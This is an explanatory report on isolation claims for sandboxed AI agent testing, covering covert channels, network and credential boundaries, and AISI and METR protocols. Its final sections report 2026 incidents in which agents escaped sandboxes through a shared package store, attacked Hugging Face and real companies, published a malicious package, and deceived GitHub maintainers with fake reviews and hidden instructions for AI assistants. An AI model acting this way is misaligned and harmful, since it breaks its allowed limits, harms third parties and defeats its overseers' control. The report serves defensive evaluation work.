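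OpenAI's tests also showed that agents can use shared hardware to communicate without breaking out of their sandboxes. According to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a report on the tests by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, agents in separate small virtual machines had no network and no shared writable files, yet passed messages through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. They also used shared storage and competition for processor time. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973. In most of the tests, the researchers had told the agents which channel to try or given them a code to use. In another test, the agents got only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the channel and the code themselves. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use.

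Software can reduce such channels but not remove them all. Agache and colleagues recommend turning off both the processor features that let two programs share a core and the merging of identical memory pages, but they say no single layer can stop every attack of this type. gVisor generally offers no protection against them.

Separate computers remove the channels that depend on a shared processor, memory or disk. They are also much more expensive, because many sandboxes can share one computer. A server with a terabyte of memory has room for up to 8,000 of the smallest programs that Amazon's customers run, by Agache and colleagues' figures. A tester can compromise by giving each experiment its own computer and letting the sandboxes within that experiment share it. Agents in the same experiment may then be able to signal to each other, but they can't use shared hardware to signal to agents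 in another experiment.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

Nobody has shown that the Linux kernel, KVM or QEMU is free of serious flaws. But for a small kernel called seL4, the developers wrote a precise specification of what it should do and used a computer to check a proof that the code does exactly that. The verified part has about 10,000 lines of code. seL4 does much less than Linux and leaves services such as file storage to separate programs.

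The proofs form a chain. The first covers the kernel's source code, which is written in the language C. seL4's developers then proved that a kernel meeting the specification has three security properties, provided that the system is set up correctly:

- Integrity: a program cannot change data without permission.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another program's access to resources.
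- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn another program's information without permission.

On some processors, a further proof covers the machine code that runs. Heiser (2026), whose research group created seL4, explains that this matters because the compiler that turns C into machine code is a huge program that probably contains bugs, and it may interpret an ambiguous line of C differently from the proof. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, with support from the NCSC.

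seL4's developers say that since the first proof was finished in 2009, nobody has found a case in which the verified code departs from its specification. They have found defects in parts of seL4 that the proofs do not cover.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where things could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and that about 340 lines of low-level code (on Arm) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are right. They also assume that any device able to write directly to memory behaves properly. Confidentiality holds only for channels that appear in the mathematical model of the hardware, and timing is not in the model. The proof therefore does not cover messages sent through a processor's cache. Goguen and Meseguer's definition has the same limit.

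One of these assumptions has already failed. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 describe a flaw in how the kernel switches between tasks, which could let one task overwrite a stored value belonging to another. The flaw also affected verified Arm versions, because the proof assumes the switching code is correct. The developers rated its severity as medium.

The larger problem for AI testing is that the proofs do not cover the usual equipment. Test servers commonly have Intel or AMD processors with many cores and run many virtual machines. seL4's developers list both multicore operation and virtualisation on those processors as unverified, and both have had defects. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, which matters for any sandbox that uses a GPU directly. A tester would also have to run Linux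 on top of seL4 to give an agent its usual tools, and would have to set the permissions correctly. Even a correct kernel will let two sandboxes write to the same memory if the permissions allow it.

Proofs on this scale used to take experts years, but AI is changing that. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of machine-checked proof to verify the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Similar work on a hypervisor would make virtual machines more trustworthy, though the proofs would still depend on assumptions about hardware and timing.

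### Network boundaries

The simplest network boundary is a sandbox with no network card, real or virtual, because there are no network rules to get wrong. The harness can still send in commands by another route, but testers have to install every tool beforehand and cannot run tests in which an agent attacks a second machine over the network.

If a test needs a network, the safest starting point is to block all traffic by default and then permit what the task requires. A list of forbidden destinations fails whenever its author forgets one. The default block has to cover every kind of traffic, including the Domain Name System (DNS), which looks up the numerical address behind a name such as example.org. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a sandbox for coding agents that does this. The sandbox sends ordinary connections through a proxy, blocks two other types of traffic by default, and applies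 the same rules to name lookups as to connections.

OpenAI missed one of these routes in September 2026. 机器之心 reports that a model in training was trying to find information about a person from clues in a blog. When its search got stuck, the model used a gap in the DNS filtering to contact an outside chatbot. The task had nothing to do with security, so testers need careful network rules for more than cyber tests.

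A list of allowed hosts permits traffic only to named sites. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* recommends starting with common development services and adding others project by project. Programmers keep the additions in a file beside the project's code, so a colleague sees each one before it takes effect. The guide warns that an agent can still misuse a permitted service. The risk is greatest on sites where anyone can publish. For example, an agent with write access to a large code-sharing platform on the list can post messages there for anyone on the internet to read.

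A filtering proxy can also check what a request contains, for instance to block uploads to a site while allowing downloads from it. To check encrypted traffic, the proxy must first decrypt the request, which makes the proxy more complicated. The proxy can itself be attacked, because it processes text that the agent chose. In Docker's design, it runs on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, so a serious flaw in the proxy could expose that computer even if the virtual machine was not breached.

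A mirror can hold web pages as well as software packages. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped letting its most advanced models use the internet during training in October 2026. The models still had to learn to search and browse, so OpenAI collected and indexed a large number of web pages for them to use offline. A model using such a mirror can read only the copied pages, and the copies go out of date. A mirror that fetches missing pages on request avoids both problems, but it reopens a path to the internet.

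The strictest network boundary is a physical air gap. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), security experts said after the July incident that tests of the most capable models may need a completely closed environment. The air gap has to enclose the inference server as well as the sandbox. A developer can build an air-gapped laboratory if it is willing to set aside expensive chips. An outside tester who reaches the model over the internet cannot test it behind an air gap unless the developer hands over the weights or provides a place inside its own laboratory.

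### Shared services and stored credentials

An agent that breaks into a service gains whatever access the service has, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the company's package store in July 2026. OpenAI concluded in its report that blocking direct access was not enough when sandboxes could reach shared services, cloud systems and private network links that led outside.

Testers should defend any service the agent can reach from the sandbox as part of the sandbox, and give it only the connections and permissions they would give the agent. Even a package store that holds only a fixed list of packages should not accept files from sandboxes, because agents that can both read and write there can use it to exchange messages. gVisor's developers similarly write that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

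Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need the same treatment, because whoever holds one can act with its permissions. OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for its package store, and agents used it to leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. A separate read-only credential for each run that expired when the run ended would have given the agents less access and let investigators identify which run had used it.

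Forgotten credentials can let a model bypass a strong barrier. Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that got out of the container would still be confined. During development, they found that models had twice reached the virtual machine by logging in with its default credentials, without using the weakness under test. The virtual machine still confined the models, and the researchers then replaced the default keys and turned off password logins.

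Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents an agent from copying it but not always from using it. Docker stores the keys for AI services on the user's computer, and the proxy adds them to outgoing requests. By default, Docker also lets programs in the sandbox have the user's computer prove the user's identity to other servers. The private key used for this never enters the sandbox, but an agent could still use it to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow the agent to reach.

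Shared folders cause similar trouble. If a user gives Docker's sandbox direct access to a project folder, the agent's changes appear on the user's computer immediately. Some files in the folder contain commands that run automatically when the user saves a new version of the project or opens it in an editor. An agent could write commands into one of those files, and they would run on the user's computer even if the virtual machine had no flaws. Docker advises users to review the files as they would review work from an untrusted contributor. It also offers a mode in which the agent edits a private copy, but the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including any passwords left there.

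### Why a second layer may add little

Any barrier may fail, so security engineers use several, an approach called defence in depth. This helps less if the barriers can fail for the same reasons.

Suppose a sandbox has two layers, and each has a probability of 0.01 of failing at some point during a test. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

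Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.005 that the layers share a flaw which defeats both at once. Both layers fail if the shared flaw is present, or if it is absent and each layer fails for its own reasons:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0051, or about one in 196.

The shared flaw makes a complete failure about 51 times as likely and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. If one layer has failed, the probability that the other has failed too is about one in three, compared with one in a hundred if the layers were independent.

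Adding a third layer with the same flaw barely helps, because the risk stays at about 0.0050. A third layer without the flaw that fails independently with a probability of 0.01 reduces the risk to about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Making layers different usually reduces risk more than adding similar ones.

The flaws that two layers share are often ordinary. Two firewalls may load their rules from the same faulty file, or the same administrator password may open both. Firecracker and its jailer both rely on the host's Linux kernel, so they are not fully independent either. gVisor implements system calls in separately written code, in an attempt to make two layers different.

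These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure such probabilities well for a new model. They also apply to the whole test rather than a single attempt. An agent can make many attempts, and a layer that fails in 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. The agent can also save a flaw it has found in one layer until it finds a way through the next.

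### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a new design for its research systems. It assumes that an attacker may take over any single sandbox, service or computer, possibly through a flaw nobody knew about. The design has three main parts.

- High-risk or untrusted code from models has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two separate layers of network controls surround this code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of computers it belongs to. Neither a sandbox nor a service under an attacker's control should be able to change its own network limits or open new routes out.
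- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way round the other controls.

In OpenAI's design, high-risk work may not access the internet directly or indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content. When OpenAI announced the design, other research could still fetch live pages through this service with the company's case-by-case approval.

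The third part addresses the weakness that mattered most in July. The old package mirror was a shared flaw, as in the calculation above, because an agent that broke into it could get past the network controls. Two network layers protect better than one only if they do not both trust the same service. OpenAI's plan to put independent firewalls in the wider group of computers is therefore sensible, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how independent the layers are in practice.

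The September DNS gap appeared after this announcement, while OpenAI was still making the changes. OpenAI paused training for 11 days late that month. In October, it attacked its own defences and found new paths to the internet, ways for separate tasks to communicate, and the escapes from virtual machines. OpenAI says it resumed training with stronger defences.

OpenAI no longer relies on the sandbox alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents sandboxing as one measure alongside training models to behave well, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring what models do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal use of a model with tools. Monitoring can also fail, but a flaw in a hypervisor does not by itself disable a monitor that runs on another computer and reads the model's requests before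 they reach the sandbox.

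## How an isolation claim is written

An outsider can check an isolation claim only if some observation could show that it is false. The five-part form (X is isolated from Y, for flows of kind F, against an actor of ability A, during time T) states what must be true. To check it, an outsider also needs to know which routes the testers left open on purpose, which components they trusted, which exceptions they knew about, and what evidence would refute the claim.

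### The parts of a checkable claim

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation*, a guide for software engineers, recommends stating a sandbox's guarantees "as enforceable claims, not a technology label", each with the evidence it requires. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) supports this advice. It compared five sandbox products at their default settings and found that products of the same type differed widely. Three used small virtual machines, but one of these filtered the system calls of every thread in the program running the virtual machine, and another filtered none. One product's default version of Firecracker had not changed for 399 days, so "the agent ran in a Firecracker virtual machine" may describe software more than a year old.

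An isolation claim should specify what the isolation protects and from what harm. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the example of a computer that grades students' programs. A program could steal the grader's login keys, rewrite the tests so that every answer passes, use so much of the machine that other jobs stall, or leave something running after the grading ends. A barrier against one of these may not stop the others. For example, cutting off the network stops a program from uploading the keys, but not from rewriting the tests.

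Testers may also want to keep the model from learning about its surroundings. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent called OpenClaw identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox. It also inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The agent could learn all this without any data leaving the sandbox, so an isolation claim that covers only outgoing data would still have been true.

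An isolation claim should describe the model's assumed abilities specifically enough to compare them with later test results. For example, "The agent can run any command as administrator and exploit published flaws in Linux, but cannot find a new flaw in the hypervisor" is specific enough, while "a capable agent" is too vague.

Permitted routes and forbidden flows are easiest to read side by side. The University of Cambridge's guide to Docker sandboxes has one column for what an agent can reach and another for what it cannot, such as the host's processes. The first column includes outbound network access as limited by the current network policy, so a reader also needs that policy. A list of permitted hosts should also say what each host lets the agent do, such as upload files or fetch pages from elsewhere. GitLab (2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's July incident, that organisations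 should write such lists to minimise what an agent can reach through the permitted hosts. The claim should list flows between parallel runs separately, because a rule that blocks the internet may not block traffic between sandboxes.

The trusted components are those whose failure could make the claim false even if everything else worked. They usually include the hypervisor, any proxy and the harness. The claim should give each component's version. The period the claim covers should include the clean-up after the last run.

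Finally, whoever writes the claim should state what would refute it. One connection from a sandbox to a host outside the permitted list refutes a network claim, but a log without such a connection confirms the claim only if the log is complete. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore keep "inconclusive" separate from both "pass" and "fail". The software behind one of their five products had no published security flaws, but they found no academic study of it and no programme of automated testing by its developers, so they count its record of flaws as unmeasured rather than good.

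Signs of a breach can mislead too. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a page of the Hawk manual, warns that gVisor can look less isolated from the inside than an ordinary container. gVisor imitates some controls that a container would lock, and using the imitations never affects the host. METR tells testers to judge whether an agent reached the host, not whether it could see something that looked dangerous.

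### AISI's three axes

AISI published a sandboxing protocol with its toolkit in August 2025. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host system or compromising it.
- Network isolation controls how the model interacts with external systems, including the internet.

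Rating the axes separately stops a strong barrier on one axis from hiding a gap on another. The test behind AISI's 2026 incident had strong host isolation but weak network isolation, and describing it only as "isolated" would hide this difference. The tooling axis covers routes that the other two can miss, such as a web search tool that runs outside the sandbox.

Each axis has numbered levels, which testers can combine into a short code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give the threat model of their study as "AISI T0.H2.N2". They explain the code as a whole rather than number by number. It describes an organisation that runs untrusted code, such as programs written by an AI agent, on infrastructure that it controls and trusts. They list what the study excludes, including isolation between different customers, leaks through the processor's hardware, and attacks on the system that manages the sandboxes.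 Someone worried about agents in parallel runs sending each other messages would need different evidence. The code makes tests easier to compare, but a full claim must also state the period, the trusted components and the exceptions.

AISI intended its toolkit and documentation to help the senior staff responsible for a test and its technical leads choose a level case by case, rather than have the protocol choose one automatically. Its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, likewise describes matching containment to the risk of the work. Deciding case by case lets testers consider details that a fixed rule would miss, but the result depends on how well they judge the risk. When AISI published the protocol, its main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. A team still considering only accidents a year later could have chosen too low a level for a model able to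 attack real systems. A claim should therefore record both the level and the reasons for choosing it.

### Hawk's "standard" and "strict" levels

METR's Hawk manual offers a detailed public example of isolation claims. A tester using Hawk launches a batch of tasks, called an eval set, with one configuration file. Each task comes with its own description of the sandbox it needs, often written by a different author. Hawk has two isolation levels, and the default is "standard" unless the operator of the Hawk installation changes it.

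| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| METR's advice | Use for tasks that cannot run at strict | Use for every test that can run this way |
| Barrier in front of the host's kernel | None by default | gVisor or a small virtual machine |
| Privileges | A program may gain privileges it did not start with | A program cannot gain privileges it did not start with |
| Who may grant internet access | The task's author | Whoever configures the eval set |
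| Internet access if nobody grants it | None | None |

Under the strict setting, Hawk will not start a task that specifies internet access if the eval set allows none. If the eval set lists permitted hosts, that list replaces the task's. Under the standard setting, a tester who runs someone else's task gets the network access its author chose, unless the tester reads the task's sandbox description and changes it.

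"Strict" means that whoever launches the tests controls the network, and that the sandbox has fewer privileges and a stronger barrier around it. The names of the levels do not show whether a run was offline, because a strict run can have access to the whole internet if the eval set grants it, and a standard run has none if the task does not specify any.

METR's rule for choosing a level is simpler than AISI's because it does not require judging risk. But the tasks it leaves at the standard level are those with awkward technical needs, which are not necessarily the least dangerous. The manual also does not specify how capable a model each level should be able to contain.

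Some protections apply at both levels when Hawk runs on Kubernetes, its usual system for managing containers. A sandbox cannot reach the operator's private cloud network or the cloud service that hands out credentials. Containers working on one sample (a single problem in a test) cannot contact those working on another. Each attempt gets a new disk and new network rules, which Hawk destroys afterwards. All internet traffic leaves through one public address. The owner of an outside system could use that address to trace an attack to the Hawk installation, but would need more information to identify the run. METR warns that these guarantees do not apply if a tester uses Hawk with another kind of sandbox.

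The manual admits several limits:

- At standard, a task whose author defines a container but does not name a stronger barrier runs directly on the host's kernel, unless the operator has changed the default. METR advises testers to check the final settings before assuming that gVisor is in use.
- The separation between samples depends on network rules applied to the sender. The shared area of the cluster in which the sandboxes run is not itself a boundary. Sandboxes also share computers, so the rules do not rule out covert channels through the hardware.
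- An agent can send data to a permitted host, even through the strict level's proxy.
- If an attacker took over the harness, it might be able to change the network rules, because the harness may have permission to edit them.
- A tester can allow graphics processors at strict, but any container that uses one then runs on the host's kernel without the extra barrier.
- Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR tells testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Hawk can block these tools at strict, but only if the operator has turned that restriction on.
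- Hawk does not yet test a sandbox for ways out before a cyber test begins.

The strict level makes a claim easier to support because Hawk rejects a run if it cannot apply one of the level's controls, instead of starting a weaker sandbox. A run that started at strict is therefore evidence that the controls were in place, provided Hawk works as described and the tester did not switch on an exception. Because the manual page is undated and much of Hawk's behaviour depends on the operator's settings, a report that a test "ran at strict" should also give Hawk's version, those settings and the eval set's configuration.

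### A worked example

Suppose a report says "the evaluation ran in an isolated environment" about a cyber task in which an agent attacked two target machines and installed Python packages as it worked. The testers ran many attempts in parallel and used controls like those of Hawk's strict level. The table expands the quoted sentence into a full claim and shows how someone could check each part.

| Part | What the claim says | How to check it |
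|---|---|---|
| Protected | The tester's other systems, the hidden answers, the other attempts and all outside computers | Sets the scope, so there is nothing to check |
| Assumed ability | The agent can run any command as administrator and use published flaws, but cannot find a new flaw in the hypervisor | Trust, informed by tests of the model |
| Permitted routes | The agent's machine to the two targets; download requests to two named PyPI hosts through a proxy; commands and results between harness and sandbox; text between harness and inference server | Configuration and test |
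| Forbidden outward flows | All other traffic, including name lookups sent to outside servers | Configuration and test |
| Forbidden flows between attempts | All network traffic and shared files | Configuration and test |
| Trusted components | Harness, proxy, hypervisor and cloud provider, with versions where the tester can find them | Configuration for the versions; trust that the components work |
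| Period | From the creation of each attempt's machines until their deletion | Configuration and deletion records; trust that deleted data is gone |
| Known exceptions | The agent can put data in the addresses it requests from PyPI; attempts on one computer may signal to each other through its hardware | Test for the size of the first; partly test and partly trust for the second |
| Refuting evidence | A connection from a sandbox to any other outside host, or one attempt's data in another attempt | Logs, if they are complete |

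To check the configuration, a reader needs the settings in force, which may differ from those the tester asked for. METR tells testers to generate the final settings before a sensitive run and read them. Interpreting them takes some knowledge of the system. When Hawk's proxy handles a sandbox's traffic, the usual list of permitted hosts is empty because the real list is in the proxy's network policy. Someone who read only the usual list would wrongly conclude that the sandbox had no internet access.

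A tester can confirm that a barrier blocked a particular connection, but can't establish from tests or settings that the hypervisor has no undiscovered flaw. For that, the tester has to trust the hypervisor's developers or rely on evidence such as a long record of outside attempts to break it.

The PyPI exception is large enough to matter. If the proxy accepts addresses in which the agent can choose 2,000 characters from a set of 64, each request can carry up to 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. The testers could remove the exception by copying a fixed list of packages into the sandbox beforehand. The claim would then be stronger and shorter, because it would no longer include PyPI or the proxy.

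The parts of the claim rest on evidence of very different quality. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a weakest-link rule for a related problem, deciding what a test in a sandbox proves about an AI system in real use. Under their rule, a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If e₁ to eₙ are the strengths of the evidence for its necessary parts, then

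strength of the claim ≤ min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

An isolation claim is rated by the part with the weakest evidence because an agent needs only one way out. If the ratings were averaged, ten well-tested firewall rules could make up for a hypervisor that nobody had examined. A tester with weak evidence for one part can still make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on it. For example, "An agent that stayed inside its virtual machine could not reach any outside host except PyPI" needs no evidence that the virtual machine would contain the agent.

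### What public statements leave out

Many public statements describe a design, but a reader of test results needs to know about a particular run. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of its new research environment, for example, describes the assumed attacker and the permitted route to online content, but not which protections were in place for a given test. METR's manual is much more detailed but, like any manual, describes what the software can do, not how it was configured for a particular run.

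Product descriptions are even less informative about tests. In an engineering article about its three main agent products, Anthropic explains that it uses sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls to limit what agents can do. It also reports that containment received the most engineering effort and produced many of the most surprising security failures. But each product has its own containment design, and Irregular ran some of Anthropic's cyber tests, so a reader cannot assume that a test had the same boundary as a product from the same developer.

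*RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, is a better example. Agents have to rebuild existing software, and the researchers name two ways of cheating that the isolation is meant to prevent: reading the hidden reference or grading files on the same machine, and downloading the original program. In one set-up, the agent has no network route to the outside and can contact only a local reference server and the model. The researchers confirmed this by trying to reach public internet addresses.

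The researchers also state the limits of their isolation. On Android, an agent could in principle recover the reference app from the emulated phone, and they do not guarantee that all outgoing traffic is filtered. They therefore conclude that their measures "reduce exposure but do not establish hard network isolation". Stating these limits takes only a few sentences, so lack of space is a poor reason for a vague claim.

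Readers can look for the same information in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results. If a card gives a score on a cyber test but not the network rules, readers cannot tell whether the model could have reached real systems. They also cannot properly compare the score with another developer's, because an agent that can download tools has an advantage over one that cannot. The card should state how capable the developer assumed the model to be.

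Developers might fill these gaps more consistently if they had a shared format. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that AI companies support, wrote to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in response to a request about the security of AI agents in general. The Forum listed unsafe configuration among its four main security concerns and pointed to significant gaps in guidance on giving agents access to tools. It asked for better methods of evaluating agents but did not propose a standard way to describe a test environment.

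### How much detail to publish

An attacker can learn a lot about the boundary from a full claim. An intruder could look up known flaws in the listed versions, and a future model might learn the layout of its own test environment from its training data. AISI cited security and the integrity of its evaluations when it released only the scenarios in its container-escape benchmark that are based on known types of vulnerability, and it kept a private set for its own tests. METR also withholds some information from the model during a run. When Hawk blocks a request to use a provider's web search, the error message omits the strict level and the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test may read it.

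These reasons justify withholding some details but not a whole claim. Exact versions, internal addresses and unrepaired flaws can help an attacker, but the period covered and the name of whoever approved internet access are of little use. An agent with a command line can also discover many of the network rules by trying connections, and OpenClaw worked out much more than that about AISI. METR's error message conceals a setting that METR publishes in the manual, so the message hides it only from a model that has not learned the manual's contents. Security engineers generally assume that attackers will learn a system's design, and a boundary that depends on secrecy is weak against a model that may have read about it.

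Known exceptions are the hardest part to publish safely. Even a general description of an unrepaired weakness could help an agent, as OpenAI's tests of covert channels showed. A tester can publish the effect without the mechanism (for instance, "attempts on the same computer may be able to exchange small amounts of data") and give the full version to a reviewer who agrees to keep it confidential. The public then has to rely on the reviewer's judgement, so the tester should name the reviewer in the published claim and list the parts they checked.

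## Claimed and actual isolation in three cases from 2026

The OpenAI, Irregular and AISI tests that reached real systems differed in whether the agents' internet access was blocked. OpenAI had a boundary between its agents and the internet, but the agents broke through it. Anthropic and Irregular believed they had such a boundary, but nobody had set one up. AISI had deliberately left its agents' internet access open.

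Whether a boundary broke, was absent or was open hardly matters to the owner of a system under attack, but it matters to anyone reading an isolation claim. The claim may have been correct for weaker models if the boundary later broke, but it was false for every model if the boundary was absent. Where the boundary was open, no one had claimed isolation, and the testers were relying on the model to keep to its task.

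Except for the wording of Anthropic's prompts, the claims come from reports the three organisations published after the incidents, when they already knew what had failed.

### OpenAI: a broken boundary

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the tests ran in sandboxes separate from the public internet and the company's internal infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another.

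In fact, they shared a package store, Artifactory, which gave them a route to one another and, through previously unknown flaws, to the internet.

The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: filling in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make the store fetch the files, but it left a file there. On May 12, another agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with the help of these notes. On the same day, other agents used access tokens that were already public to write to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, through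 the company's web cache.

OpenAI noticed parts of this activity well before it understood what was happening.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
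| July 5 | The store had failed the night before, and responders found that someone had administrator control of it | Took the store offline, revoked credentials and set up a new copy |
| July 7 | Nothing new | Resumed cyber tests |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the store | Stopped ExploitGym and investigated |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

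Responders had worked out on June 27 that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. But on July 5 and 6, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The repairs removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that agents had used to become administrators, but many sandboxes could still reach the store. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

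The new protections failed within hours. The first runs that METR examined started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and shortly after midnight agents reached a public bug-tracking site. Later on July 8, agents built a new message board out of folder names, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. METR counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by July 13. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, but they could do more together than alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments to help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own attempts.

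On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the break-in only because agents had also attacked its research systems, which set off the July 19 alert. When OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. Nearly eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first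 saw disallowed internet access.

The claim that runs were isolated from one another was never true. METR understands that the store was never designed to separate its users' activity. A much weaker model could have left messages there if it had come up with the idea.

The claim about the internet held for direct connections but not for paths through the store. It also depended on OpenAI's assumptions about how capable its models were. OpenAI says it chose its controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and some of them worked. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network rules blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the store.

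The claim of isolation also failed between earlier and later runs. Replacing the store on July 6 erased the old messages but did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board existed. The company believes that this training rewarded improvised communication between agents and probably made a new board more likely. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the new store and used it to become administrators again. To keep runs separate, testers therefore have to remove what agents leave behind and consider whether the model learned from earlier runs in which isolation had failed.

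### Anthropic and Irregular: an absent boundary

Anthropic's prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines in Irregular's test environments were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies that led to a misconfiguration. The prompts asked the model to retrieve a flag but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

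Anthropic knows of four incidents, which involved seven runs. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model had difficulty reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained passwords and other credentials, reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records.

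Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its fictional environment that told new employees to install a Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model looked for ways to pay for a phone number, including cryptocurrency and credentials for payment services, before it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

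An internal research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real. In the remaining incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its incident, and had found three incidents by the next day. The two affected companies it had reached by July 30 had not detected the attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and that the January incident was discovered only in August. At least one of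 Irregular's environments had therefore been open to the internet about six months before either company found out.

The simplest part of the claim, that the test machines could not reach the internet, was false regardless of the models' abilities. A tester could have discovered this before the first run by trying to open a public web page from one of the machines. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet route among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Responsibility for the claim was divided because it appeared in Anthropic's prompt but described machines in Irregular's environment.

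### AISI: an open boundary

AISI claimed to isolate its agents only from its other systems, and that claim was accurate.

Between July 25 and 28, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35.

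Most of the actions were part of one long attack by a single Mythos 5 agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the sequence from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words related to its task and found a project that it apparently thought was part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and, in a bug report, hid instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read it.

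A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. That person then warned everyone that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to post a favourable review that was meant to look independent. It planned to wait a few minutes so that the two posts would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier posts to make them appear harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

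One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The agents ran in sandboxed virtual machines but could reach each other through the open internet.

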